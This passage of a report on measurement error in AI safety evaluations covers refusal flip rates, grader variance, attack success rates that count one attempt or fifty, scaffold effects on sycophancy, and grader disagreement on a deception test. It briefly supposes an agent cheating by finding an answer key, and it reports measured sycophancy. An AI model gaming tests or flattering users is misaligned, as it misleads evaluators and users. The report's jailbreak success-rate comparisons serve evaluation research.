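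Repeated answers also make it easy to miscalculate the standard error. An evaluator with 500 prompts and ten answers to each may treat the results as 5,000 independent answers and report a standard error of 0.42 points. The correct standard error is 0.95 points if the result is meant to apply to new prompts, and 0.32 if it is meant to apply only to the same 500. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling the answers this way in their own data gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the 99 problems they used.

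The best number of runs depends on what a prompt costs. If *c*<sub>p</sub> is the cost of adding one prompt and *c*<sub>g</sub> the cost of generating and scoring one answer, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the number of runs that gives the smallest standard error on a fixed budget is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\text{repeat variance}}{\text{item variance}} \times \frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

When an expert has to write and check each prompt, at 20 times the cost of an answer, the best number of runs per prompt in the example is √(1.25 × 20) = 5. When prompts are free, it is best to run each one once and spend the money on more prompts. A small pilot with repeated runs is still useful, because one run is not enough to estimate the repeat variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs for this.

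### Why pairing makes repeats worthwhile

In a paired comparison, subtraction removes the item variance that two readings share, but not the repeat variance. Suppose two methods use different scaffolds, but the checkpoint has the same chance of a harmful answer to each prompt under both, so all the item variance cancels. Each method still contributes 0.05 of repeat variance. With 500 prompts and one run per prompt under each method, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 without pairing. With ten runs per prompt, it falls to 0.4 points with pairing and 1.3 without.

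Wang gives a similar calculation for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The table shows the smallest gap that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Analysis | Two scaffolds, 500 prompts (points) | Two models, HumanEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 3.7 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 2.6 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 2.8 | 8 |
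| Paired, averaged over runs | 0.9 | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging each remove one kind of noise and leave the other, so neither helps much alone. Together they reduce the detectable gap on HumanEval from 12 points to between 2 and 4. This also explains why Wang recommends averaging over runs while Zhou and colleagues found that it gains little. Zhou and colleagues studied the interval around one model's score, where item variance dominates. Pairing removes most of that variance, so averaging then makes more difference.

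To check how general the pattern is, Wang calculated the paired variances for every pair of models on many benchmarks, using millions of scored answers. The repeat part was usually larger than the item part. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers to each problem, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the repeat part. With one run per model, the total variance of the difference on one question was close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy. An unpaired analysis would give twice that for two models of equal accuracy.

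Wang reanalyzed two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The runs were indistinguishable in an unpaired analysis. In a paired analysis, the gap between them was 1.7 standard errors, still below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. When Wang also averaged each run's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap was 3.5 standard errors.

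All of these comparisons pair two models on shared questions, whereas a comparison of methods pairs two procedures on one model. The law of total variance applies to any difference between two scores, so an evaluator can split the variance of the difference between two methods in the same way. Wang attributes the covariance only to the shared questions, because two separately generated answers are independent once the question is fixed. This explanation holds for two methods that each generate their own answers, but not for graders who score the same saved answers. Those graders also share the randomness in the answers, so the difference between their scores can vary far less than *p*(1 − *p*) suggests.

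The sizes may not carry over to other kinds of evaluation either. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and Wang notes that other kinds remain to be tested. Averaging has another limit, because with enough runs even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. In one of Wang's examples, two models have a 60% and a 61% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Enough repeats would show that they differ, but someone would still have to decide whether one percentage point matters.

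### How often a refusal flips

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) directly measured repeat noise in safety tests of four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each. Each model received each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

Larsen's flip rate is the share of requests whose answers did not all get the same label. Across the five runs at each temperature, it averaged 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Gemma 3 12B had the lowest rate at both temperatures, 4.9% and 12.6%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 5.1% to 23.6%.

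A benchmark's overall result can be fairly stable even when many individual answers flip between runs. The invented checkpoint above, with 100 coin-toss prompts out of 500, would have a flip rate of about 19% over five runs, but its harmful rate would vary by only 1.0 points from run to run because most of the flips cancel out. The flip rate also rises with the number of runs. The same checkpoint would have a flip rate of about 10% over two runs and 20% over twenty, so flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are not comparable.

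Flips matter more when the evaluator needs a verdict on each prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen took the most common label among all 20 answers to a request as the verdict. A single answer agreed with this verdict 92.5% of the time. Using three answers raised the agreement to 95.1%, and using ten raised it to 97.8%. With the temperature held fixed and the most common of five labels as the verdict, a single answer agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0. The last two figures are probably a little high, since the single answer is one of the five used to decide the verdict.

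A majority verdict also measures a different quantity from a rate. If a model complies with a request on 30% of attempts and refuses on the rest, more runs make the majority verdict of "refusal" more certain, but the verdict doesn't show the 30% compliance rate. To estimate a harmful-answer rate, the evaluator should average the scores instead of taking a vote. One run per prompt then gives an imprecise but unbiased estimate.

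Setting the temperature to 0 reduces flips but doesn't remove noise from the evaluation. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that item noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and repeat noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same. Unlike averaging, lowering the temperature can also change the quantity being measured. If people will use the model at temperature 1.0, its harmful rate at 0 may be the wrong quantity to estimate. Larsen measured the lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, at temperature 1.0, possibly because the answers had become less coherent.

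Even at temperature 0, the models did not always give the same text for the same request. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text all five times for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen thinks the likely cause is that rounding in the graphics processors can vary with how the software groups requests.

Some of the flips came from the grader. Larsen looked at the requests for which all five responses at temperature 0 were identical, so any difference in labels had to come from the grader. The grader gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 were grading noise. The grader ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed, but a lower temperature doesn't guarantee consistent labels. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) report that a grader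 in a database-migration test changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items at temperature 0.

The noise also depends on the subject of the request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same label. By that definition, 89% of 112 copyright requests were unstable, while none of 15 self-harm requests were. Zhang found the same contrast between copyright and harassment when rewording a grader's instructions. A benchmark with many copyright requests will therefore tend to have a larger repeat variance, and evaluators should not use a variance estimate from a benchmark with a different mix of subjects.

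### Adding the grader to the calculation

So far the calculation has treated the grader as given. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out for psychological tests in 1972, extends the calculation to every part of a method. It treats the prompts, graders and wordings in an evaluation as samples from larger sets that the evaluator could have used. A first experiment, called a G-study, varies each of them and estimates its variance component. A planning study, or D-study, then divides each component by the number of prompts, graders or runs in a proposed evaluation to predict the standard error before the evaluator runs it in full.

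Suppose the graders that an evaluator might reasonably choose differ in strictness, and that this moves the harmful rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. The grader variance is then 0.03² = 0.0009. With *N* prompts, *R* answers per prompt and *M* graders who each score every answer, the variance of the reading is

$$\frac{0.04}{N} + \frac{0.05}{NR} + \frac{0.0009}{M}$$

| Design | Standard error (points) |
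|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one run, one grader | 3.3 |
| The same with ten runs | 3.1 |
| The same with one run and three graders | 2.2 |
| 5,000 prompts, one run, one grader | 3.0 |
| Naive figure for 500 prompts, with no grader term | 1.3 |

Running each prompt ten times means generating and grading 5,000 answers, but it barely reduces the standard error. Using three graders cuts the standard error by a third and takes only 500 answers and 1,500 gradings. The naive standard error, calculated from one grader's item scores, is 59% too small. Adding prompts makes this underestimate worse, because the naive error keeps shrinking while the error from the choice of grader stays the same. If all the errors are normally distributed, a naive 95% interval would contain the average over all such graders about 58% of the time with 500 prompts and about 22% with 5,000.

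*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied this theory to language-model evaluations under the name "total evaluation error". For the safety example, Messing gave four models 36 prompts from the MLCommons benchmark AILuminate, which yielded 141 answers after exclusions. Three graders then scored each answer repeatedly under several wordings of their instructions. The variance of the average score was divided as follows.

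| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between graders in overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Graders disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Rewordings that affect graders differently | 12.4% |
| All other sources | about 6% |

The graders are involved in 73% of the variance, and this share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one grader was left out. Most answers were clearly safe, and the variance came mainly from the roughly 6% that were borderline.

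Repeated scoring contributed less than 0.5% in Messing's analysis, where each item was a prompt and one saved answer. The repeats measured how often a grader scored the same text differently. They did not capture variation in a model's answers, which Larsen measured, so the result doesn't show that repeat noise is negligible in safety tests.

The effect of rewording alone was also below 0.5%, which seems to contradict Zhang's 24-point swings. This may be partly because Messing allowed only rewordings that kept the same rubric and answer format, while Zhang's may have changed what counts as harm. Messing also averaged over graders, so a rewording that makes one grader stricter and another more lenient counts toward the 12.4% instead.

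In this example and in one on political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the real error was roughly two to three times the reported one. For the safety test, the planning study predicted that using three graders and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single grader and wording. Using five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

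Messing also checked the intervals on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In simulations with language-model graders in place of the voters, naive 95% intervals did reasonably well with 100 comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained the average over all the study's graders and wordings only 78% of the time.

The variance shares from AILuminate do not transfer to other methods. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam scored with an answer key instead of a grader, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so an evaluator should spend the budget on more questions. Because the shares vary between methods, Messing recommends a small pilot with the actual prompts and graders rather than a fixed rule.

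### When a grader's error is bias

The 3.3-point figure in the example applies when the grader is drawn at random. If a laboratory instead always uses the same grader, and that grader reads 3 points too high, every reading has a bias of 3 points. Repeated readings with new prompts will scatter by 1.3 points, which matches the naive figure.

The same 3 points become variance if each laboratory picks its own grader, because readings then scatter between laboratories. They also count as variance if a laboratory uses one grader but claims that its result would hold for any competent one. In ISO's terms, the error affects reproducibility, where the grader changes between readings, but not repeatability, where it stays the same.

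Messing's method combines the two views. The statistical model treats graders as fixed because evaluators choose them deliberately, but the predicted standard error includes a term for new graders. Messing acknowledges that this makes the intervals too wide when only a fixed panel matters. In simulations of that case, the intervals contained the target 99% to 100% of the time rather than 95%.

Three graders are also too few to estimate the variance between graders well. If three graders drawn at random from a normally distributed population have a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% confidence interval for the population's standard deviation runs from about 1.6 to 19 points. Messing's 43.8% also comes from only three graders, so it is at best a rough guide to how much graders generally differ. The graders available to an evaluator are also hardly a random sample, since a few companies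 make most of them.

Evaluators can choose whether some errors act as bias or as noise. For example, a grader that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. If the answers always appear in the same order, this is a bias, and repeating the comparison won't reduce it. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends randomising the order, which turns the preference into noise that averages out. Randomising also makes the preference visible, because a grader that always picks the first answer will pick a different answer when the order is swapped.

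When an evaluator compares two models, a grader's bias cancels only if it is the same for both. Messing's analysis does not cover graders that are stricter with some models than with others.

### Where randomness defeats pairing

Pairing cancels only the variation that two readings share, and with one run per method they may not share much. If the evaluator runs the same method twice on the 10% checkpoint, the correlation between the two sets of item scores is only 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. About 50 of the 500 prompts will get a harmful answer in one run and a harmless one in the other. An evaluator comparing two different methods might read through disagreements like these to learn how the methods differ, even though they arise by chance.

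More prompts would shrink the standard error of the average gap but would not show which disagreements are real. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that, in general, a real effect on a particular item looks the same as chance when there is only one trial per item. Telling them apart takes at least two runs of each method on each item. Using the same random seed for both methods does not help if their prompts or scaffolds differ, because the same random numbers will then select different words.

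The problem is worse for agents, which are models that carry out a task through multiple actions. Each action changes what the agent sees next, so an early difference between two runs affects everything after it. If two runs with the same history choose the same next action 90% of the time, only about 12% of pairs will still be on the same path after 20 steps. Runs that have diverged may have little in common beyond the task and its general difficulty.

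Few agent benchmarks have enough tasks to average this out. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which agents do 89 tasks on the command line. The published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks, and they separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard. Messing's intervals also include the variation between tasks and between scaffolds, and they separate none. The effect of the same scaffold change also varied between models, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. An evaluator who measures the gap between two scaffolds on one checkpoint may therefore learn little about the gap on another.

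An evaluator can compare two graders using the same saved record of an agent's run, just as with saved answers. To compare two scaffolds, the evaluator has to run each one several times on every task, because the same record can't be used for both.

Correlated errors cause a different difficulty, because they make graders agree without making them right. When the errors of *M* graders have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

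$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\,\bigl[\,1 + (M-1)\rho\,\bigr]$$

If the graders' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the three graders in the example give a standard error of 3.0 points rather than 2.2, and adding more graders would not bring it below 2.8. Comparing the graders in pairs doesn't reveal this. The typical gap between two of them would be 4.2 points if their errors were independent, but with the correlation it is only 2.3. An evaluator who estimated the graders' errors from this gap would put them at little more than half their real size.

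### Precision between laboratories

Everything above could happen inside one laboratory, but reproducibility in ISO's sense also requires different laboratories to test the same thing. Government institutes have begun to run tests together. In *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes describes its first exercise, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, as a proof of concept. A later exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

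The third exercise tested agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered cybersecurity. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity evaluations (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), focuses more on problems of method than on the models' results.

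In the part on fraud and leaks, two models acted as agents on tasks in English and eight other languages. Two more models graded a record of each run, and human annotators then judged the same records. Because the graders shared saved runs, as in the design described above, the randomness of the agents does not affect the comparison between graders. Seah and colleagues removed another source of noise by writing the agents' tools by hand. Some of the original datasets used a language model to simulate the tools, and its output could differ between runs.

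Their measure of grader quality is the discrepancy rate, the share of tasks on which a model and the human annotator disagree about pass or fail. It probably understates how often independent graders would disagree. The annotators could see the models' verdicts while making their own, which may have drawn them towards agreement. The rate also leaves out tasks that the annotators found impossible to assess, where graders may differ most.

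The design does not isolate differences between laboratories. Singapore ran the main tests, and the participants then analysed the results for their own languages. If the Korean results differ from the Kiswahili ones, the cause could be the agent's command of the language, the translation or the annotators' standards. At least two laboratories would have to assess the same records in the same language to separate these causes, and they would also have to run the agents themselves to test the whole method.

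In an invented example of such a study, three laboratories each run the same written protocol three times on the same checkpoint and prompts.

| Laboratory | Harmful rate (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 11, 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 14, 13, 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 9, 8, 10 | 9 |

The variance within each laboratory is 1, so the repeatability standard deviation is 1.0 points. The three laboratory averages have a variance of 7. As in the formula for item variance, 1/3 is subtracted for leftover repeat noise, which leaves a variance of 6.7 between laboratories. Adding the variance within laboratories gives a reproducibility variance of 6.7 + 1 = 7.7, so the reproducibility standard deviation is 2.8 points.

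Two readings from the same laboratory would typically differ by 1.4 points, and two from different laboratories by 3.9. A regulator comparing one developer's figure from laboratory 1 with another's from laboratory 2 would need the 3.9-point figure, which neither laboratory could discover by repeating its own tests. The 2.8 is only a rough estimate, since it comes from three laboratories. It also doesn't explain why laboratory 2 reads high, which could be due to its copy of the grader, its servers, or a hosted model that changed between test days. Laboratory 1 could check the grader by running its own copy on laboratory 2's saved answers.

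## How far do methods disagree about the same model?

Unlike laboratories that follow one written protocol, evaluators who design their own methods often aren't trying to measure the same quantity, even when they give their results the same name. An "attack success rate" might be the share of harmful requests that a model answers on a single attempt, or the share that it answers at least once in 50 attempts. The second rate can be much higher than the first.

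### One attempt or fifty

Attack success rates come from red teaming, in which testers try to get a model past its safeguards. *Comparison requires valid measurement* sets two conditions for comparing these rates. The quantities the rates are meant to estimate must be comparable (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A clinical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, and recruiting more patients would not fix that.

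Suppose each attempt at a request has a 2% chance of success, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K = 1 - 0.98^{50} = 0.64$$

A method that makes one attempt per request will correctly measure a 2% success rate, and a method that counts any success in 50 attempts will correctly measure 64%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* found that a published comparison of two attacks on the same model had measured their success differently. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an established one. They collected 392 answers to each request for their own attack and used the most harmful-looking one, but collected a single answer to each request for the established attack. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 answers, so the 58-point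 gap doesn't show which attack is more effective.

An evaluator can't convert one kind of rate into the other from the averages alone. The previous section described three checkpoints that all give harmful answers 10% of the time. If a perfect grader scored 50 independent attempts at each prompt, the results would be very different:

| Checkpoint's behaviour | Harmful on one attempt (%) | Harmful at least once in 50 (%) |
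|---|---|---|
| Harmful 10% of the time on every prompt | 10 | 99 |
| Harmful half the time on a fifth of prompts | 10 | 20 |
| Always harmful on a tenth of prompts | 10 | 10 |

*Comparison requires valid measurement* found a similar effect when it repeated part of Huang and colleagues' experiment with 49 answers per request at each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, some requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. A request that goes from 0% to 2% hardly changes the average for one attempt, but it will probably succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

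The number of attempts can also make an elaborate attack look better than it is. In a large comparison by Chu and colleagues, the strongest attack on one small Llama 2 model succeeded on 88% of requests, counting any success in about 50 attempts. Their baseline, the plain request asked once, succeeded 31% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports that 83% of the same plain requests succeeded at least once when each was asked 50 times at a high temperature. Most of the attack's apparent advantage therefore came from trying more often, and the remaining 5-point gap may not reflect a real difference because the two studies used different graders. Evaluators can calculate both kinds of rate later if they save the result of every attempt, but usually not from the totals alone.

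### Results that don't fit the categories

Methods can also differ in how they treat results that are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful. On multiple-choice tests, a program sometimes can't extract a choice from a model's answer. Gringras analysed the data twice, once counting these answers as unsafe and once leaving them out. Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.6 points lower on safety with one scaffold than without it when these answers counted as unsafe, and 0.6 points higher when they were left out. For Claude Opus 4.6 with the map-reduce scaffold, the choice changed the estimated loss of safety from 14.7 points to 10.7.

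The choice can matter more in tests of agents, because an agent may cheat, for instance by finding the answer key instead of doing the task. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent succeeds honestly 40 times, passes by cheating 30 times, and fails 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator excludes the runs with cheating. The 40% measures how often the agent does the task as intended, and the 70% measures how often it produces a passing result. The 57% estimates how well the agent would do if it couldn't cheat, but only if it cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it, the 57% is too high.

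### When a grader makes different mistakes on different models

Two methods with the same estimand can still disagree because one or both measure it badly, and the test items may be at fault. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, and in some categories, plain requests succeeded 80% to 94% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that many of the requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, the paper judges one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. If a model answered all ten, the measured success rate would be 100%, although perhaps only one answer broke the rules.

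A subtler problem is that a grader may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. The expected reading, from the first section, is *dp* + *f*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true harmful rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two systems that both give harmful answers 50% of the time. The grader is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet it measures a harmful rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. To produce these rates, the grader must catch 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of harmless ones on the first system, but catch 90% and wrongly flag 30% on the second.

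Unequal errors can also reverse the order of two systems:

| | True rate (%) | Detection rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Observed rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 13.5 |
| System 2 | 15 | 60 | 2 | 10.7 |

System 2 is more harmful but looks safer. A routine check of the grader might not reveal the problem, because its overall accuracy is 94.5% on System 1 and 92.3% on System 2. Most answers are harmless, so missing 40% of System 2's harmful ones lowers the grader's accuracy by only 6 points.

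If the evaluator knows both error rates, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-positive rate}}$$

But the error rates have to be measured on the system under test. If the evaluator measures them on System 1 and uses them for both systems, the corrected rates are 10.0% and 6.7%. System 1's rate is now right, but System 2's is further from the truth than it was before the correction. The gap between the two systems is still in the wrong direction and has grown from 2.8 points to 3.3.

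There is some evidence that real graders err in this way. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a report by Andriushchenko and colleagues that a rule-based grader and one built on GPT-4 both often misclassified Claude 2.1's safe answers as harmful because the model had an unusual way of answering safely. Such mistakes were rare with other models. The same problem can affect comparisons between attacks on one model. Some attacks confuse a model into producing irrelevant or invented text, which common graders tend to count as a success. The paper recommends reporting a grader's error rates separately for each model and each attack, which few studies do.

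### Question format and scaffold

Gringras varied the method on a larger scale, testing the February 2026 versions of six models on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social prejudice, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses the right requests. The fourth tests for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's stated opinion. Each model answered largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers.

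In a smaller experiment on question format, five of the models answered 220 questions twice, once by choosing from listed options and once in their own words.

| Test | Safe or correct, listed options (%) | Safe or correct, own words (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
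| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

The models looked less safe but more knowledgeable when they chose from listed options than when they answered freely. On the sycophancy test, they may have looked less safe because the options include the answer that agrees with the user, though the experiment did not test that explanation. A language model graded only the free answers, so lenient grading could also explain part of the gap. An audit of 30 free answers to BBQ questions found no leniency, but the auditor was another language model.

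The scaffolds had smaller effects on average. The pooled safety rate was 75.9% with no scaffold, 75.1% with ReAct, in which the model reasons and uses tools in a loop, and 75.0% when a second copy of the model criticised the first one's answer. With map-reduce, it was 68.6%, the 7.3-point loss mentioned in the first section. The effect of map-reduce varied widely between benchmarks and models. It lowered the TruthfulQA score by 19.3 points and raised the refusal benchmark score by 8.4. Across all the benchmarks, it lowered Opus 4.6's safety rate by 15.5 points and raised Llama 4's by 0.9.

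On the sycophancy test, the models moved in opposite directions. This table shows the percentage of answers that resisted the user's opinion. The format figures come from 70 questions and the map-reduce figures from 500, all with listed options. Gemini is missing because the provider served a different version of it for this test.

| Model | Listed options | Own words | Change | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Change |
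|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 42.1 | 75.0 | +32.9 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 60.0 | +2.9 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1 | 48.6 | +16.4 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1 | 53.6 | +31.4 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 15.0 | 29.3 | +14.3 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |

The map-reduce scaffold made Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic on this test and Llama 4 much less so. Its average effect was only +0.4 points, so an evaluator who saw just the average would conclude that the scaffold made no difference.

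Statisticians call this a method-by-model interaction. The effect of changing the method depends on the model, so no single correction works for every model. Adding 7.3 points to every map-reduce score would be right on average over the four benchmarks, but on the sycophancy test it would leave Opus 4.6's score 9.5 points too low and Llama 4's 26.1 points too high. An evaluator could work out a separate correction for each model and test, but only by running both methods on every combination, and those corrections would not apply to a new model.

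An evaluator who knew the cause of the interaction might be able to predict it. On 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras restored the answer options that map-reduce usually drops. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers without a scaffold, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. GPT-5.2 recovered only 40% of its loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. The missing options therefore probably explain most of the loss for Opus 4.6 and little or nothing of the loss for Llama 4.

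To try to explain the sycophancy test results, Gringras examined the smaller questions that the models wrote when splitting up a problem. When these questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 75% of the time, compared with 60% when they didn't. Half of Opus 4.6's sets of questions repeated such details, compared with only a quarter of Llama 4's. This fits the two models' opposite shifts, though DeepSeek repeated the details most often and lost only 4.2 points. The analysis was exploratory and can't show that the repeated details caused the sycophancy.

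### Findings that depend on the scoring program

An early version of Gringras's study identified refusals with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. Gringras later regraded the 11,622 answers on the refusal benchmark with a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. The two graders agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

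The study had reported five exploratory findings using the keyword program, and only one stayed roughly the same after regrading. DeepSeek's score on borderline requests had seemed to fall by 14.2 points, but with the new grader it rose by 3.6. A 28.6-point fall in another measure disappeared. The share of intermediate steps that seemed to leak harmful information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. The keyword program had often misclassified a model's long reasoning as partial compliance, so it made the most errors on answers from scaffolds, which the study was about.

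Even a program that only extracts a letter from a multiple-choice answer can favour some models. Llama 4 tends to discuss several options before settling on one. Taking the last letter it mentioned instead of the first raised its score on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0%, and made no material difference to the other models' scores. In a side experiment, Gringras found a 48-point gap between two commercial agent frameworks on the same questions. One framework tended to write sentences such as "I can determine that", and the program had read the word "I" as the letter of an answer. Fixing this reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the answers next to their scores, after testing many alternative statistical choices had not revealed it.

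### One number for safety?

Gringras also measured how reliable a model's average score over the four benchmarks and four scaffolds would be, using a coefficient from generalizability theory called G. G is the share of the variation in the models' averages that comes from consistent differences between the models rather than from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds used. It was estimated at 0.251. By these figures, consistent differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, while the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds adds scatter of about 4.5 points to each model's average. Tripling the number of benchmarks and doubling the number of scaffolds would raise G to only about 0.51.

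However, the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, so the average could be anywhere from completely unreliable to quite reliable. The calculation uses only five models, and leaving out just the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58. The result is a reason not to base a release decision on the composite, but it doesn't show that the composite is uninformative.

The choice of scaffold can change a model's score greatly, even though in this study it explains 0.5% of the variation in individual answers, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% reflects only each scaffold's average effect, in which gains and losses cancel. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek's score differed by 47.5 points between its best scaffold and its worst.

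The study also has a possible conflict of interest, since Gringras built most of the testing software with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without Opus 4.6, the average loss from map-reduce falls from 7.3 points to 5.6. The scaffolds were simple ones written for the experiment, so commercial systems may behave differently.

### How the disagreement compares with a rerun

A difference between two methods' results means little if repeating one method would change its result by as much. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of difference for a test of deception in conversation. In their software, one language model plays a user talking to the model under test, and another grades the transcript against ten written criteria. The result is the share of conversations that meet every applicable criterion.

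GPT-5.5 complied in 82% of 120 conversations in which Grok 4.3 played the user and GPT-5.5 was also the grader. Fogliato and colleagues then repeated or changed one part of this setup at a time.

| What they repeated or changed | Compliant conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| Graded the same transcripts five more times | 81–83 |
| Ran the conversations again, three times | 82–87 |
| Used GPT-5.5 in place of Grok 4.3 as the user | above 90 |
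| Asked the grader for less or more evidence of a violation | about 80 to above 90 |
| Used three different graders on the same transcripts | 80–95 |

Running the conversations again moved the result by up to 5 points, and changing the grader moved it by up to 15. Randomness in the conversations can't explain the difference between graders, because all three read the same ones. The effect of changing the user is harder to interpret, because Grok 4.3 may have put more pressure on the model than GPT-5.5 did, in which case the two versions measured behaviour under different conditions.

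The shares of conversations flagged by the GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 graders differed by only 2 percentage points, but the graders gave different verdicts on 26 of the 120 conversations. Of the 36 conversations that at least one grader flagged, both flagged only 10. The percentages imply that GPT-5.5 alone flagged about 12 and Opus 4.7 alone about 14. Because this split is so even, a McNemar test would find no significant difference between the graders' flag rates, yet Cohen's kappa is only about 0.3. Opus 4.7 more often flagged small concessions the model made under user pressure, and GPT-5.5 more often flagged factual slips. The graders had the same instructions but seem to have applied different standards for what counts as deception.

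The number of criteria also matters, because a conversation fails if it breaks any of them. If a grader has a 2% false-positive rate on each of ten criteria and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly fail 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or 18%, of compliant conversations. Splitting one broad criterion into several narrow ones can therefore make a model look worse even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

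Fogliato and colleagues also tested three models with each of the three graders. The table shows the percentage of conversations that complied.

| Grader | GPT-5.5 under test | Opus 4.7 under test | Grok 4.3 under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

On average, the Opus 4.7 grader gives results 16 points higher than the GPT-5.5 grader. Adding 16 points to each of the GPT-5.5 grader's results would predict 98%, 80% and 66% for the Opus 4.7 grader. The actual results are 80%, 97% and 67%, so this correction is off by 1 point for Grok 4.3 and by 17 or 18 points for the other two models. Bland and Altman's limits of agreement for the two graders would be about −18 to +50 points, although three models are far too few for a good estimate.

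As graders, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked themselves first. This is consistent with graders preferring their own writing style, but doesn't prove it. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the criteria, and a model might comply more easily with rules it helped write. Grok 4.3 ranked itself second and scored all three models between 95% and 99%.

### Do rankings survive?

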